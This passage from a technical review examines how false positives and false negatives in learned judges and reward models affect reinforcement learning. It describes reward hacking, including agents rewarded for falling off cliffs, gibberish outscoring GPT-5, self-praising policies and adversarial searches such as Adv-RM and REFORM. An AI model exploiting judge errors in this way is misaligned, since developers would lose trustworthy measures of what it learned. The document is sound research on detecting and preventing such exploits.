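Huang and colleagues name two weaknesses of this comparison. The first is state entanglement, in which the judge's score reflects shared words and not the resulting state. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" differ by one word but lead to very different states. The second is composition insensitivity, in which the score does not account for whether the agent has completed every part of an instruction, and in the right order. An agent that performs maintenance and then turns off the machinery may score as well as one that turns it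 off first.

To test for both, they took matching pairs of behaviour and instruction and altered one side.

| Alteration | Behaviour | Instruction | Still a match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | Screens in reverse order | Original | Usually not |
| Negated | Original | "Do not" added | No |
| Reordered | Second task, then first | First task, then second | No |
| Truncated behaviour | First task only | Both tasks | No |
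| Truncated instruction | Both tasks | First task only | Arguably yes |

The judges still gave high scores to pairs in which the instruction was negated or the behaviour was reordered or truncated. Reordered and truncated behaviour matters most for training, because an agent can produce it. High scores for negated instructions show that the judges handle negation poorly, but an agent cannot exploit this because it does not control the instruction. The judges' training had already included similar altered pairs as negative examples, so this weakness is hard to remove through training.

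Ordinary test pairs gave little warning. For Crafter, a survival game resembling a two-dimensional Minecraft, the ELLM- judge reached a reported precision of 0.98, yet the agents trained on it did badly. (The F1 score and recall in the same table imply a precision of only about 0.76, so the reported figure may be too high.)

### Rewards for falling off cliffs

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to grab a key and escape from a room. Huang and colleagues mapped where the judge gave rewards during training and found that it rewarded the agent across large parts of the room, including for falling off cliffs. In the third game, a Minigrid task, the agent has to visit objects in a set order. The judge made both kinds of error there, often rewarding agents before they reached the goal and often failing to reward them when they did.

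The table compares agents trained with different extra rewards. The curiosity reward uses a method called DEIR, which rewards the agent for seeing new things. Scores are based on how reliably an agent completes each subtask, and the last column averages the three games.

| Extra reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter | Relative to curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 | −28% |
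| Curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 | |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 | −49% |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |
| Pixl2R and curiosity | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 | −38% |
| ELLM- and curiosity | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 | −27% |

The four set-ups with a similarity reward scored 27% to 49% below curiosity alone. Without curiosity, agents trained with either judge also scored lower in every game than agents with no extra reward, although ELLM- scored almost the same in Montezuma's Revenge.

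The judges' errors do not explain the whole loss. Huang and colleagues found that the walkthrough for Crafter hindered the agent. It led towards mining a diamond and had no instructions for events such as a zombie attack. Even a perfect judge of those instructions might have hurt the agent's performance.

### Simulated judges with one kind of error

Huang and colleagues separated the two errors by replacing the learned judge with simulated ones that read the agent's position directly from Montezuma's Revenge. One judge missed a set percentage of the true subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-off reward of 0.1 at wrong locations covering a set percentage of the map. False positives lowered the final score more than false negatives did.

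The same percentage produces different amounts of error here. Suppose a map has 1,000 locations and ten subgoals worth 1 point each. At 20%, the first judge withholds 2 points of reward and the second offers 20 points in the wrong places.

A second experiment covered three rooms of the game and used another curiosity method, RND. Learning speed is the area under the reward curve.

| Agent | Learning speed | Reached the exit |
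|---|---|---|
| No curiosity, no judge | All failed | 0% |
| No curiosity, perfect judge | 0.287 | 100% |
| Curiosity, no judge | 0.550 | 100% |
| Curiosity, perfect judge | 0.608 | 100% |
| Curiosity, judge that rewards near misses | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Curiosity, judge that ignores order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The near-miss judge gave a small reward anywhere within a certain distance of a subgoal, which could include the bottom of a cliff. With the judge that ignored order, agents kept walking to the exit door without the key they needed to open it. They could have received more reward by completing every step, but curiosity was not enough to change their behavior.

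Huang and colleagues treat the agent that had curiosity but no judge as the extreme case of false negatives, since it receives no reward for any subgoal. It learned much faster than either agent with false positives, and they conclude that false positives are worse than false negatives.

But the agents without curiosity show how much harm false negatives can do. They always reached the exit with a perfect judge and never reached it without a judge. Missing every subgoal did little harm only when curiosity could solve the task by itself. Huang and colleagues did not test the two faulty judges without curiosity, so the experiment does not show which error is worse for an agent that depends on the judge.

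### Flipped rewards in a robot task

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, earlier tested both errors on a robot arm that learns to reach a target position. They changed negative rewards to positive, or positive to negative, at a set rate. The arm learned the task even when the false negative rate was very high, but its performance fell sharply as the false positive rate rose.

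Their explanation is that a false positive draws the robot towards a wrong state, whereas after a false negative the robot can still learn from other successful attempts. The rarity of success probably also matters, as it does for a judge's precision. If 1% of steps end at the target, a false positive rate of 10% adds about ten false rewards for every genuine one, while a false negative rate of 10% removes only a tenth of the genuine rewards.

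These flips were random, so no wrong position had a higher average reward than the target. False positives can therefore slow learning even when the agent has nothing to exploit.

Lin and colleagues responded by eliminating false positives. Their reward is positive only when the robot's observation is identical to the goal observation, which almost never happens in a continuous world. To obtain positive examples, they relabel past attempts as if the state the robot reached had been the goal. With this reward, robots did about as well as with rewards based on the true state, even when pushing a rope into a given shape using camera images.

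### The theoretical argument

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the asymmetry, based on earlier work on heuristic-guided reinforcement learning. They treat the judge's reward as an estimate, h, of how much reward the agent can still expect from its current state. If the goal is n steps away and each step discounts the reward by a factor γ, the true value under the best policy, V*, is γⁿ. With γ at 0.99 and 100 steps to go, V* is 0.37. If the judge wrongly credits several subgoals, its reward might correspond to only 20 remaining steps, which would make h 0.82.

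The gap between the learned policy and the best policy has two parts. One is how far the agent falls short of the best policy for the modified rewards. The other, called bias, is the error from using the modified rewards at all. Up to a constant factor, the bias is at most

(sum of V* − h along the best policy's path) + (sum of h − Ṽ* along the learned policy's path)

where Ṽ* is the best achievable value under the modified rewards, and both sums discount later steps.

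Underestimates increase the first sum only to a limited extent, because h cannot fall below zero. Overestimates can increase the second sum, which covers the states the learned policy visits, so the sum grows further if the policy learns to favor overestimated states. If h is "pessimistic" in a technical sense, the second sum cannot be positive. Huang and colleagues conclude that false positives, but not false negatives, loosen the bound.

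This conclusion is too strong, because pessimism also requires the estimate for a state to be no higher than the value implied by the estimate for the next state. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the true values two steps and one step before the goal are 0.81 and 0.9. If the judge gets the first right but misses the second and gives it 0, neither estimate is too high. But the second estimate implies a value of only 0.9 × 0 = 0 for the first state, which is less than 0.81, so false negatives can break the guarantee too. A looser upper bound also does not mean that an agent will do worse, so the case for the asymmetry depends mainly on the experiments.

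### A one-time reward minus its frequency

Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI, replaces the continuous similarity reward in three steps:

1. Score a set of true matches and choose a threshold that at least 90% of them pass.
2. Pay a reward only once per instruction, when the similarity first reaches the threshold, and then move to the next instruction.
3. Subtract the share of time steps in the previous round of training on which the similarity for that instruction passed the threshold.

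The reward is therefore max(1 − frequency, 0) when the judge accepts, and 0 otherwise. If the judge accepts "climb the ladder" on 2% of steps, the reward is 0.98. If it accepts on 60% of steps, probably because it often accepts by mistake, the reward falls to 0.40.

The paper's pseudocode sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of true-match scores, which would reject about nine in ten true matches. The reported recall of 95% to 98% and the stated guarantee both fit the 10th percentile instead.

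The guarantee covers only false negatives. A threshold based on true matches alone can have any false positive rate, because it does not depend on how non-matches score. The one-time reward and the frequency term limit how much an agent can gain from the false positives that remain.

Each cell in the table gives the score with Pixl2R, then with ELLM-.

| Reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
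| Original similarity | 0.142 / 0.150 | 12.4 / 19.4 | 9.4 / 10.8 |
| One-time reward | 0.137 / 0.151 | 31.2 / 29.7 | 10.7 / 11.1 |
| One-time reward minus frequency | 0.162 / 0.156 | 37.5 / 33.6 | 8.0 / 9.4 |
| Original similarity and curiosity | 0.176 / 0.178 | 17.3 / 30.9 | 10.4 / 11.8 |
| One-time reward minus frequency, and curiosity | 0.267 / 0.279 | 57.7 / 56.2 | 11.0 / 13.1 |
| Curiosity only | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |

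Averaged over the games, the full remedy raised scores by 67% with Pixl2R and 22% with ELLM-. Most of the gain came from Minigrid. In Montezuma's Revenge, the remedy made rewards for falling off cliffs rare. It worked best there when combined with curiosity, which kept the agent exploring between the infrequent rewards.

In Crafter, the one-time reward helped a little, but subtracting the frequency of positive judgments brought scores below those with the original similarity reward. The agent has to drink water repeatedly to survive, and the frequency term lowers the reward for these necessary repetitions as well as for false positives.

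Curiosity alone is harder to beat. Agents trained with the full remedy and curiosity outperformed those trained with curiosity alone by more than half in Montezuma's Revenge but only slightly in Minigrid, and they still did far worse in Crafter. The better reward therefore made the instructions clearly worth following only in Montezuma's Revenge.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose games with extremely sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives. They add that rewarding partly correct behaviour can sometimes help an agent explore.

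### Random errors in training language models

Language models offer a test outside games. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Python problems using GRPO and randomly flipped some of the verdicts. They measure a judge's quality by

J = recall − false positive rate

which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. They compared two judges with a J of 0.3, averaging five runs for each.

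| Judge | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|
| No errors | 20.8% |
| 70% false negatives, no false positives | 16.0% |
| 70% false positives, no false negatives | 14.6% |

The model solved about 12.8% before training, so training with either judge still improved it. False positives did more harm than false negatives, but by only 1.4 points.

Rad and colleagues present this as support for their theory of late training, but the theory implies the opposite. In that theory, the error remaining after t steps eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives, but only in proportion to 1/t if there are some.

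Their formula, in which the speed of learning is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, explains the result better. On a prompt that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the judge with false negatives accepts 3.8% of responses, so its rewards have a standard deviation of 0.19. The judge with false positives accepts 74%, which gives a standard deviation of 0.44. Learning is therefore 2.3 times as fast with false negatives in the limit of large groups, and about 1.25 times as fast with the groups of eight that Rad and colleagues used. On prompts that the model solves more than half the time, learning is faster with false positives. This suggests that, for random errors at equal J, false positives slow learning more than false negatives do on hard prompts, and less on easy ones.

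In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), one experiment makes false positives and false negatives equally harmful by design. For each group of responses, one random draw decides whether to turn all passes into failures, and another decides whether to turn all failures into passes. If only one happens, every response has the same reward and GRPO learns nothing from the group. If both happen, the advantages change sign. Swapping the two error rates does not change the chance of each outcome, so the experiment cannot show which error is worse.

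Plesner and colleagues also trained policies against two language-model judges that predicted whether programs would pass their tests. Both judges had recall above 90%, but the smaller one had lower precision. Its policy reached a peak score of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for the larger judge's policy and 0.900 with real tests, so high recall alone did not ensure a high score. But each result comes from a single run, and precision also falls when a policy writes fewer correct programs, so low precision may partly result from poor training.

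### Errors that depend on the output

A learned similarity judge's errors are mostly systematic. A frozen judge usually gives the same output the same score, and it tends to give similar outputs similar scores. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm from these errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can learn to trigger them.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested faulty checkers in controlled experiments on arithmetic tasks. A checker that wrongly accepted responses containing "python" reduced the policy's accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. When the checker instead wrongly accepted responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The paper warns that overall error rates and J do not predict such differences, though the error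 patterns it tested were artificial.

Systematic false negatives can also stop progress. In the same experiments, accuracy stalled when the checker rejected correct answers across a whole domain. When it rejected answers in English, the policy switched to Chinese.

Some natural false negatives have done more measurable harm than natural false positives. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of the mathematical answers that a rule had rejected were correct. Rechecking rejected answers with a small model raised the policy's average score from 51.82 to 54.46. When false negatives depended on the format of the answer, correcting for them during training raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. By contrast, programming tests that accepted some wrong programs raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.20. These studies used different tasks and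 models, so their results cannot be used to rank the two errors directly, but they do show that removing false positives regardless of how many false negatives this adds is a poor general rule.

The worst outcomes still come from false positives. When the judge wrongly rejects a correct output, the policy can often find another one that the judge accepts. When false positives are easy to reproduce, accuracy can fall almost to zero while the reward keeps rising. False negatives become just as serious when the judge rejects almost every correct output, as happened to the game agents without curiosity.

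### A confidence threshold for robots

In the robotics paper *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) accept more false negatives to reduce false positives. A world model, which is a learned simulator, generates videos of a robot's attempts. A vision-language model judges whether each attempt succeeded, and the robot's policy then trains only on the successes, both real and simulated.

When the judge answered only yes or no, it accepted too many failures. On 40 attempts labelled by people, it accepted 8 of the 18 failures and rejected 7 of the 22 successes. More than a third of the attempts it accepted were therefore failures, which the policy would have learned to imitate. Guo and colleagues now count an attempt as a success only if the judge assigns "yes" a probability above 0.8, and they report substantially fewer false positives.

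A strict threshold suits this method because the world model can easily generate another attempt to replace a rejected success. It would work less well if successes were rare or if the judge consistently rejected one valid way of doing the task. As with the four imitations of a novelist, a strict threshold also cannot remove a false positive that scores higher than the genuine matches.

The simulator can also cause false positives, because even a perfect judge of its videos would accept an attempt that fails in reality but succeeds in the simulation. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the simulator only on expert demonstrations, it showed success in 11 of 20 interactions that had failed in reality. After they added the robot's own attempts, including failures, to the training data, this happened in only 1 of 20, but the number of real successes shown as failures rose from 2 to 4 out of 30.

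After two rounds of training, the robot's average success rate rose from 46.0% to 86.8%, compared with 75.2% when the policy trained only on successful real attempts. Guo and colleagues did not train policies with different thresholds, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from the stricter judge.

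## Testing a judge for false positives before training

Guo and colleagues needed only 40 labelled attempts to see that their robot judge was too lenient. Even a much larger test can miss rarer false positives that training can still find.

### What a perfect test score rules out

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 random pairs of texts that do not match, and the judge correctly rejects them all. If its true false positive rate on such pairs is p, the probability of this result is

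(1 − p)^3,000

which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only rates above 0.1%. For any large number n of pairs without an error, the limit is roughly 3/n.

A false positive rate of 0.1% is high enough for training to exploit. If the policy's outputs resemble the test pairs and each of 3,000 prompts gets 16 outputs, the judge accepts about 48 false positives in one pass through the prompts. On a hard prompt where one output in 1,000 matches the target, false positives are as common as genuine matches, so even the optimal policy under a KL penalty is correct only about 50% of the time. The false positive in the earlier graded example initially had a probability of 1 in 100,000, so a developer would need to test about 300,000 random pairs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

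The calculation also applies only to outputs like those in the test. The different-author pairs used to test the Austen judge contain no machine-written imitations, so adding more such pairs would tighten the limit without testing the judge on what the policy writes. Altered pairs, such as the negated and reordered instructions in the game experiments, are a better test, but they cover only weaknesses that someone has thought of.

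### Genuine targets against imitations

The simplest improvement is to compare the judge's scores for genuine examples of the target with its scores for imitations. For a style judge, the genuine examples could be passages by the author that were not in the judge's training data, and the imitations could come from the policy before training.

Li, Jin and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind at Meta (*Aligning Autoresearch*, 2026; reported in Novaknown, *A Potential Solution to AI Slop*, 2026). They removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from a well-written research paper and had a language model write a replacement of similar length. A judge then saw the original and the replacement, in both orders, and chose the better one. With Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 as writers and judges, the judges preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When the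 judges used standard machine-written rubrics instead, the model's section scored higher every time.

The rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey. They rewarded sections that summarised the whole paper and penalised experts for leaving out details on purpose. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics had a similar fault.

A small test can reveal errors this common. If a judge prefers the imitation 63.5% of the time, the chance that ten independent comparisons show no such error is about 1 in 24,000. The LessWrong post *on slop 1* reports a smaller, blind comparison of human paragraphs with a model's rewrites. The author preferred the human text in 90% of cases, and the language-model judge preferred it in 5%.

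Li and colleagues asked their judges to pick the better section, not the one that read more like an expert's work. The judges' choices are false positives only if the target is expert writing, and published writing varies in quality. After Li and colleagues corrected the rubrics, human sections outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points for papers with high-quality writing but by only 0.37 for papers with low-quality writing. The genuine examples in such a test therefore need to be chosen carefully.

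The test should also use the same judge and rubric as the training run. With the corrected rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B still scored model-written stories and Wikipedia sections above the human originals, while the three stronger judges favoured the originals.

### Searching instead of sampling

A judge that passes these checks may still have rare false positives, and an optimised search can find them much faster than random sampling. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo et al., 2026) tested a reward model that ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.4 and GPT-5's answers averaged +17.5, and no random string outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. But when a search used the reward model's scores as feedback, 97.6% to 100% of the gibberish it produced outscored GPT-5's answers.

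A developer who tested only the 800 random strings would have put the error rate on gibberish below about 0.4%. That estimate would have been correct for random gibberish but would not have protected against a search. The result shows what the reward model accepts, but not what a policy would find during ordinary training, because the search had no KL penalty and was designed to go beyond natural language.

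### Adv-RM: searching for disagreement between two judges

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for errors in a way that also labels them. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacking policy to write responses that the reward model under test scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly. The attacking policy's reward for a response is

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above a threshold, and R₁ − C otherwise

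where R₁ is the standardised score from the model under test, R₂ the standardised score from the second model, and C a constant large enough to make missing the threshold always worse. The threshold is the average R₁ of an ordinary model's responses to the same prompt.

With λ at 10, a response that scores 2.5 on R₁ and 2.0 on R₂ gets −17.5, while one that scores 1.5 and −2.0 gets 21.5. The large λ steers the search away from responses that both models score highly, even if the two scores differ. In a synthetic test with a "gold" reward model, as in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's study, the attack succeeded 93% of the time. Weighting the two models equally reduced this to 16%, and removing the threshold reduced it to zero.

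To find false positives without human labels, Bukharin and colleagues keep a response only if R₁ is above the threshold and the disagreement, R₁ − λR₂, is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses. A response with such extreme disagreement should be unlike the training data and is probably poor. The synthetic test supports this, since disagreement had a strong negative correlation with the gold score for the attacking policy's responses (−0.70). The correlation was almost zero for ordinary responses (−0.05), so small disagreements are a poor guide to quality.

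The table shows how often the attack succeeded on three leading reward models. An attack succeeds when the reward model prefers the adversarial response and the evaluator prefers the alternative. The last column is for a policy trained against the reward model for three times the optimal number of steps.

| Reward model | Adv-RM, human evaluators | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Long training, human evaluators |
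|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The human figures come from 50 examples per method. The low figure from Llama 405B for the 70B model suggests that the attack often fooled this evaluator too, so language models may be unreliable for confirming what a search has found.

The Skywork reward model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the Nemotron 70B model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the Nemotron 340B model to responses without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly to the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models, so a list of exploits from one judge is a poor test of another.

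Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 adversarial responses to the training data, each paired with an ordinary response and marked as the rejected one, and trained a new reward model from scratch. Policies trained against the new model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with conventional training. In the synthetic test, peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality began to decline later. The whole process takes about three times as much computing power as standard training.

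These were reward models for general quality, but the same search could test a similarity judge if a suitable second judge existed. The search misses any false positive that both judges share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. For example, two style models would probably agree on copied text, as they did in Tran and colleagues' comparison.

### REFORM: steering a bad answer towards a high score

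REFORM, a method by Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, needs neither a second reward model nor reinforcement learning to run its search. To find false positives, it starts with a language model trained on preference data with the labels swapped, which therefore tends to write bad answers. At each step, REFORM takes the k most likely next tokens and chooses the one with the highest value of

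reward for the text so far + α × log(probability of the token)

Suppose α is 0.1 and there are three candidate tokens. The first has a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0.4, which gives it a value of 0.33. The second has a probability of 0.1 and a reward of 0.9, which gives it a value of 0.67. The third has a reward of 1.0, but its probability is 0.001, so its value is only 0.31. REFORM picks the second token, which raises the reward while keeping the text fluent. To find false negatives, REFORM starts with a model that writes good answers and steers it towards low rewards.

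The label comes from the model that wrote the answer. This saves human work, but some labels may be wrong because steering toward a high reward can also make a bad answer better.

For retraining, Pathmanathan and Huang generated variants for the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model was most confident. They kept a bad variant if it outscored the good answer in its pair, and a good variant if it scored below the bad answer. They then tested the retrained model on responses with added padding, repeated harmful phrases, misspelled harmful words or harmful words in capitals. On average, these changes reduced its accuracy less than they reduced the original model's. The final version of the work, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), reports an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45% across several models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen-14B.

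In the 2025 experiments, random changes and prompts based on known attributes found false positives about as well as REFORM did. REFORM had a clear advantage only for false negatives. The original reward models scored the right response higher in just 63% and 69% of ordinary test pairs, so false positives may have been common enough to find without a guided search.

### A benchmark of speech-quality metrics

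In October 2026, Alavi and Williamson ran the same attack on four widely used speech metrics, including DNSMOS. These metrics predict ratings of sound quality, not likeness to a speaker, so their failure rates do not apply to similarity judges, although the protocol could.

The attack works on the output of a codec, a model that compresses a recording into numbers and reconstructs it. A small policy, trained with GRPO to raise the metric's score, shifts these numbers by a fixed total amount. The result counts as a hack if it meets two conditions:

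- The score is more than 0.3 points above the score for the same recording after compression and reconstruction alone.
- At least one independent measure, such as intelligibility or word errors, has become worse by more than a set margin.

Comparing with the reconstructed recording matters because the codec itself changes the score. If Alavi and Williamson had used the raw recording, DNSMOS would have appeared more hackable than it is (18% instead of 14%) and NISQA less so (84% instead of 90%).

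For each metric, they also trained five attackers that differed only in their random seed. The table shows the share of 500 test recordings on which the attacks succeeded.

| Metric | Average of five attackers | Most successful attacker | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISQA | 89.6% | 91.6% | +0.95 |
| SSL-MOS | 20.5% | 25.2% | +0.19 |
| DNSMOS | 13.6% | 20.0% | +0.12 |
| UTMOS | 5.7% | 7.6% | +0.14 |

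NISQA failed on most recordings, although researchers commonly use it as a reward. A metric's accuracy on ordinary recordings did not predict its rank.

In a separate experiment, five attackers had success rates ranging from 0% to 38% against the same fixed metric. A developer who ran only the least successful attacker would have concluded that the metric was safe. An unsuccessful search is therefore weak evidence of safety, much like a random test that finds no errors.

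The attack was mild, and Alavi and Williamson ran no listening test. The damage to recordings that had fooled SSL-MOS barely changed their scores on two other quality metrics. This family of attacks rarely succeeded against UTMOS, but the metrics might rank differently under stronger attacks.

### Whether new errors replace the old ones

Retraining a judge on known false positives may just move its errors elsewhere. Alavi and Williamson tested this by retraining SSL-MOS on successful attacks for up to three rounds. The table gives average attack success over three runs. The gradient attack changes the sound wave directly and has access to the metric's internal calculations. Agreement is the correlation between the metric's and listeners' rankings of speech systems, on datasets unlike the metric's training data.

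| Version of SSL-MOS | Attack through original codec | Attack through second codec | Gradient attack | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 22.6% | 6.5% | 99.9% | 0.73 |
| One round | 5.0% | 16.1% | 100% | 0.69 |
| Two rounds | 1.7% | 14.1% | 100% | 0.68 |
| Three rounds | 13.7% | 12.7% | 100% | 0.64 |
| Three rounds, all three attacks | 8.2% | 1.6% | 84.1% | 0.55 |
| Random changes instead of attacks | 1.9% | 20.0% | 100% | 0.70 |

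Patching against the original codec gave no protection against the other two attacks. The higher success through the second codec may be noise, because the results varied so much between runs. Training on all three attacks gave broader protection but reduced agreement with listeners the most. Random changes of the same size worked as well as the patches against the original attack, and they need no search.

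Patching still helped when Alavi and Williamson used the metric as a reward for a model that removes noise from speech. With the unpatched metric, the reward rose by 0.26 while PESQ, an older quality measure that compares speech with the clean recording, fell by 0.23. After three rounds of patching, the reward rose by 0.27 and PESQ fell by only 0.03. But the signal-to-distortion ratio fell by about 6 decibels in both cases, so the patched metric still rewarded considerable damage.

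The evidence on reward models is more encouraging but narrower. Adv-RM's attack became less successful with each round of retraining and stopped working after two, but this shows only that the same kind of search finds nothing more. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial examples made the resulting policies worse, probably because the examples were too alike. REFORM's retrained model handled capitalised words slightly less well than the original, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by 0.6 and 1.7 points on the two datasets. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that the retrained model is robust in general.

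Li and colleagues tracked errors through training. They had a language model revise the prompt that generates the rubrics so that human sections would score higher than the current policy's. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B with the new rubrics and repeated the process. In the table, GPT-5.6, which was not the training judge, applied the rubrics, and the human originals score 10 by definition.

| Policy | Round 1 rubrics | Round 2 rubrics | Round 3 rubrics |
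|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training on round 1 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After training on rounds 1 and 2 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

After the first training round, the policy outscored the human originals on the rubrics it had trained on. But on the round 2 rubrics it scored 7.0, down from the untrained model's 10.4. A low score was expected, since these rubrics were designed to expose the newly trained policy's faults, but the drop shows that training had introduced those faults. The second training round removed them and raised the score on the round 3 rubrics, which were never part of the reward, from 8.4 to 9.6.

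In a small blind comparison on their own papers, the researchers preferred the final policy's sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. Repeated patching therefore seems to have produced a real improvement, though stopping after the first round would have left a new weakness.

Rubrics can also miss changes that are easy to measure. When Li and colleagues trained a policy to continue stories, its rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, but its average sentence grew from 13 to 27 words. The human originals averaged 17. They then multiplied the reward by a score for matching the originals on countable features such as sentence length and punctuation. The average sentence fell to 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

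## Detecting exploitation during and after training

Most of the exploits in the earlier cases left traces that a developer can measure during training. For example, when Li and colleagues trained a policy to continue stories, its sentences grew longer.

| Sign | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises while other metrics fall | Exploits that only the rewarded judge accepts | Exploits that the other metrics accept too |
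| Outputs score above genuine examples | A judge that rewards something other than likeness | Exploits that score below genuine examples, and any exploit of a yes/no judge |
| Repeated outputs | One output given for many prompts | A different wrong output for each prompt |
| Abnormal length | Padding, long pauses, near-empty answers | Exploits of ordinary length |
| Copying | Wording taken from the prompt, source or reference | Paraphrased copies |
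| Missing scores | Outputs that the judge cannot process | Exploits that the judge scores normally |

Checks for repetition, length and copying take almost no compute, but each detects only the kind of exploit it was written for. A second metric can reveal an unexpected exploit, as BLEU and COMET did with the German hotel review, if it doesn't share the rewarded judge's false positive.

### How independent a held-out judge is

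Suppose the training judge and a held-out judge each accept 5% of non-matching outputs. If their errors are independent, the held-out judge accepts only 5% of the training judge's false positives and exposes the rest. If their errors have a correlation of φ, it accepts

5% + 95% × φ

of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured such correlations for nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39. At that level the held-out judge would accept 42% of the training judge's false positives.

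Choosing a held-out judge from another model family helps only somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the same formula, the held-out judge would accept 55% of the false positives if it came from the same family and 37% if it came from a different one. These percentages are only illustrations, because both studies used fixed test items and counted all errors together. The correlation on a trained policy's outputs could be higher or lower.

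Adding more judges soon stops helping. With k judges and an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For Kohli's nine judges this gives 2.2 votes, and adding similar judges could never raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* were also worth about 2.6 votes. Even unanimous answers were weak evidence, since Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those. Some of the items are ambiguous, but Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains at most about a third of the panel's shortfall.

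A held-out judge should also be unrelated to the policy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family.

It is fairly easy to check whether a rewarded scorer and a held-out scorer share a base model, as the style scorers in AuthorMix did (both were built on RoBERTa). Shared preferences are harder to detect. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately gave a policy extra reward for praising its own answers. It scored 23.7 on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows verifiable instructions, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the extra reward. But on Arena-Hard, where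 a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. The researchers suspect that the evaluator shares the preference the policy had learned to exploit.

### Counting errors among new gains

A panel is more informative when applied to what the policy has just learned. Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart and identified the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They then calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three held-out models rejected. With the weaker training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

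An error counts only if all three models reject the criterion, so the count misses any error that at least one of them also makes. The true proportions are therefore probably higher.

The types of error hardly changed during training, although the number of errors grew. Reading the errors at an early checkpoint can therefore show much of what to look for later, at least with judges like these.

### Outputs that deceived the held-out judge too

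In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues studied training judges that had learned from the held-out judge. They had gpt-oss-120b, a large OpenAI model, rate responses to general requests from 0 to 9, and used these ratings to train smaller judges based on Qwen3 models. They then trained policies against the smaller judges and had gpt-oss-120b rate the policies' responses.

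Some of the smaller judges gave only a score. Others reasoned first, and most of these were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning to match its scores. The table shows the judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary responses (100 is perfect) and what happened to the policies.

| Training judge | Agreement before policy training | gpt-oss-120b's ratings of the policies |
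|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, score only | 87.8 | Eventually fell |
| Qwen3-14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Eventually fell |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | Eventually fell |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Eventually fell |
| Qwen3-4B, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

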